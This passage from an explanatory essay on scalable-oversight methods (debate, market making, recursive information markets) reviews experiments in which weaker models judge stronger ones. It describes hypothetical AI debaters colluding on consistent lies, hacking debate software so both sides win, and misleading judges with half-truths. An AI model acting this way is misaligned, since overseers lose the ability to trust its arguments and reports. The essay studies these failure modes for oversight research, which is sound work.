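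Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that market making could compete with debate. In a debate, the judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better, but in market making she has to reach the right conclusion herself. With the 1,024 donations, she has no reason to believe the adversary if it tells her the total of each half, so she would have to follow 1,023 additions instead of ten. Shah therefore compared market making to NP and debate to PSPACE.

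Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the market maker's own forecasts. If the forecasts for both halves of the list are right, the person only has to add two numbers. Those forecasts can rest on forecasts for the quarters, and so on down to single donations, which she can check. Shah answered that the person would have to trust forecasts she can't verify, and that such arguments can be circular. A model could justify 8 − 5 = 2 by claiming that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. She would spot this with small numbers, but in long equations she might be able to check only the algebra. Hubinger and Shah agreed that experiments would help.

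The person's view can also settle on a wrong answer. In another of Shah's examples, the adversary says it picked two of 100 numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. If nobody can convince the person that the sample was unfair, the market maker will learn to predict a total near 2,500. Hubinger hoped the adversary could expose such tricks by cross-examining earlier versions of itself, but he accepted that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones.

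### Paying for information after the fact

Rewarding someone for changing a person's mind can encourage half-truths. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give the example of a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises her estimate to 40%, but a second fact puts the first in context and lowers it to 20%. Suppose a seller knows both facts and is paid according to how much she thinks he has improved her forecast. On a logarithmic scale, she would value the first fact alone at 0.31 points and the two together at only 0.04, so he tells her only the first, which misleads her.

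Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to wait until nobody has anything to add, then pay each contributor for how much they improved the judge's decision, measured by everything she knows by then. If the seller reveals only the misleading fact and someone else supplies the context, he loses 0.05 points and the other person gains 0.09. He would have earned 0.04 by revealing both facts himself. They present this as a way to extend market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. In their model, the first contributor offers something that nobody can profitably correct, and everyone else stays silent.

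A true claim can lose if defending it takes too much work. If a correct argument has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make, and exposing that rebuttal would take work worth more than the reward, nobody will make the correct argument. An honest debater facing 100 obscure claims has a similar problem.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also designed a market in which the buyer's AI assistant reads information before deciding whether to pay for it. The assistant can buy more information to help it decide, and it has to remember everything it buys. Suppose it is choosing between unhealthy rice and legumes that are toxic when raw. One seller offers the fact about the toxins, and another offers the fact that boiling removes them. If the assistant used the second fact to decide whether to buy the first and then forgot the second, it would recommend rice instead of boiled legumes. A working server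 runs this market, but the case for it is mathematical, and there is no evidence yet that it helps judges reach better decisions.

### Do the arguments help?

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker language models judge arguments by stronger ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser is randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The researchers noted that consultancy is a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate was less clearly better than letting the judge answer alone.

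Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed measuring how much a method rewards honesty. In one form, their score is

2(p_true − p_false),

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the right answer when an AI system argues for it, and p_false is the probability it gives the wrong answer when the system argues for that. The highest possible score is 2, and at zero a liar does as well as an honest system. They tested 100 school-level mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing:

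| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, for one side | 1.23 |
| One adviser, whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but its lead over the judge alone was small, equivalent to giving the right answer an average probability of about 86% instead of 81%. Longer debates were no better than short ones, perhaps because the problems were simple. The judge did much worse when it could question a single adviser than when it was shown one argument, which suggests that the conversation made the judge easier to mislead.

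A newer experiment shows more clearly when debate works. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, had a strong model answer programming or logic problems. A copy of the same model criticised or endorsed each answer, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers after hearing only the first copy defend them. The gains are in points out of 100, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

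| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Checked, one side | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In one success, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so the program was wrong to accept a sum of 3. The judge had missed this on its own but could easily check it. In one failure, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong result for an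 input of zero. The judge imagined a line of code that handled this case and dismissed the warning.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening message. Removing the later replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. The foundation could therefore get much of the benefit by giving the specialist one short critique of each entry. But Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, on problems where a computer could confirm the answer. They also didn't train the models to win, and a critic who wants the $10,000 has more reason to mislead the specialist.

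The evidence for market making is weaker. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) prompted a model to make a forecast, had the same model argue against it, and let the model revise the forecast up to nine times. It tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, ethics and common sense. The Qwen models became more accurate in 33 of 35 combinations of model and question set, with average gains of 6 to 10 percentage points. The GPT and Llama models became less accurate in 20 of 45.

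Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more on its starting point. But their experiment had no separate judge, so it tests whether a model benefits from arguing with itself, not whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model. They also used a loose test for a settled view, stopping when the last three forecasts were within 20 percentage points of one another. A forecast that rose from 60% to 70% to 80% would have counted as settled.

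Most of these experiments count correct verdicts, but a judge can reject a bad answer for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in most of them. Researchers can use the notes to check whether a model finds the real mistake. Some of the programming examples come with an argument that correctly calls a solution wrong but misidentifies the error. A judge who accepts such an argument reaches the right verdict by luck and may not do so next time. An organiser could run the same check on traders or critics before trusting them with a contest.

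### Rivals that don't compete

Debate and Hanson's contest both assume that contributors gain by beating each other. Suppose the draws send A and C to the specialist, their entries are evenly matched, and a good critique takes each submitter $300 of work. Each expects to make $4,700 by competing, but would make $5,000 if they agreed to stay silent and split the prize, leaving the specialist to decide without critiques from either of them.

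A market gives other people a reason to offer critiques. Someone with 1,000 contracts on C would gain $200 on average from a critique that made C 20 percentage points more likely to win. The foundation could therefore let traders submit critiques too, which would make it harder to get everyone to agree to stay silent. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recommend something similar for their own mechanism, which any fixed group of contributors could exploit by colluding. The possibility that another contributor will join and expose them should discourage collusion.

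Competition is harder to rely on when the contributors are copies of one AI model. If a single company owns them all, it collects the $10,000 whichever copy wins. In training, the developer controls the rewards and can make one debater's gain the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but concluded that the two could collude by telling consistent lies. They also suggested that a debater might hack the debate software so that both sides always win. The other debater could win by reporting the attempt, but this safeguard works only if that debater is still trying to win under the original rules.

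Honest debaters may also forget how to spot lies, because neither needs to once both have stopped lying. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues suggest that training against a range of earlier versions of the debaters might prevent this, but they don't consider it guaranteed to work.

Copies can also fail without colluding, because they tend to miss the same things. Suppose each critic overlooks 30% of serious flaws. Two independent critics would both overlook 9% of them. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both overlook 19.5%. If critics always missed the same flaws, 30% would go unnoticed however many critics there were. This problem is hard to avoid in debate, which works best between debaters of equal strength, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its rival can't refute. The easiest way to get equal strength is to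 use two copies of one model.

Elasky and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point, because their critics were copies of the models they criticised and still found mistakes the judges had missed. But the copies had no reward at stake and no reason to cooperate with those models. Gho and colleagues also used one model in both roles and assumed it would act in good faith.

Shared weaknesses matter for mixed crowds too, because Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar's guarantee holds only if some members are reliable. In a crowd of a thousand people, some probably are reliable, but a thousand copies of one model may all be reliable or all unreliable. If they are all unreliable, the judge can discover this by checking their work, but she can't find a better source among them.

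A buyer who relies on AI contributors would therefore do better to use models from several developers and to include some people. Models from different developers may still miss the same errors if they learned from similar data. The buyer could measure this by planting known errors in a few entries and counting how many of them every critic misses.
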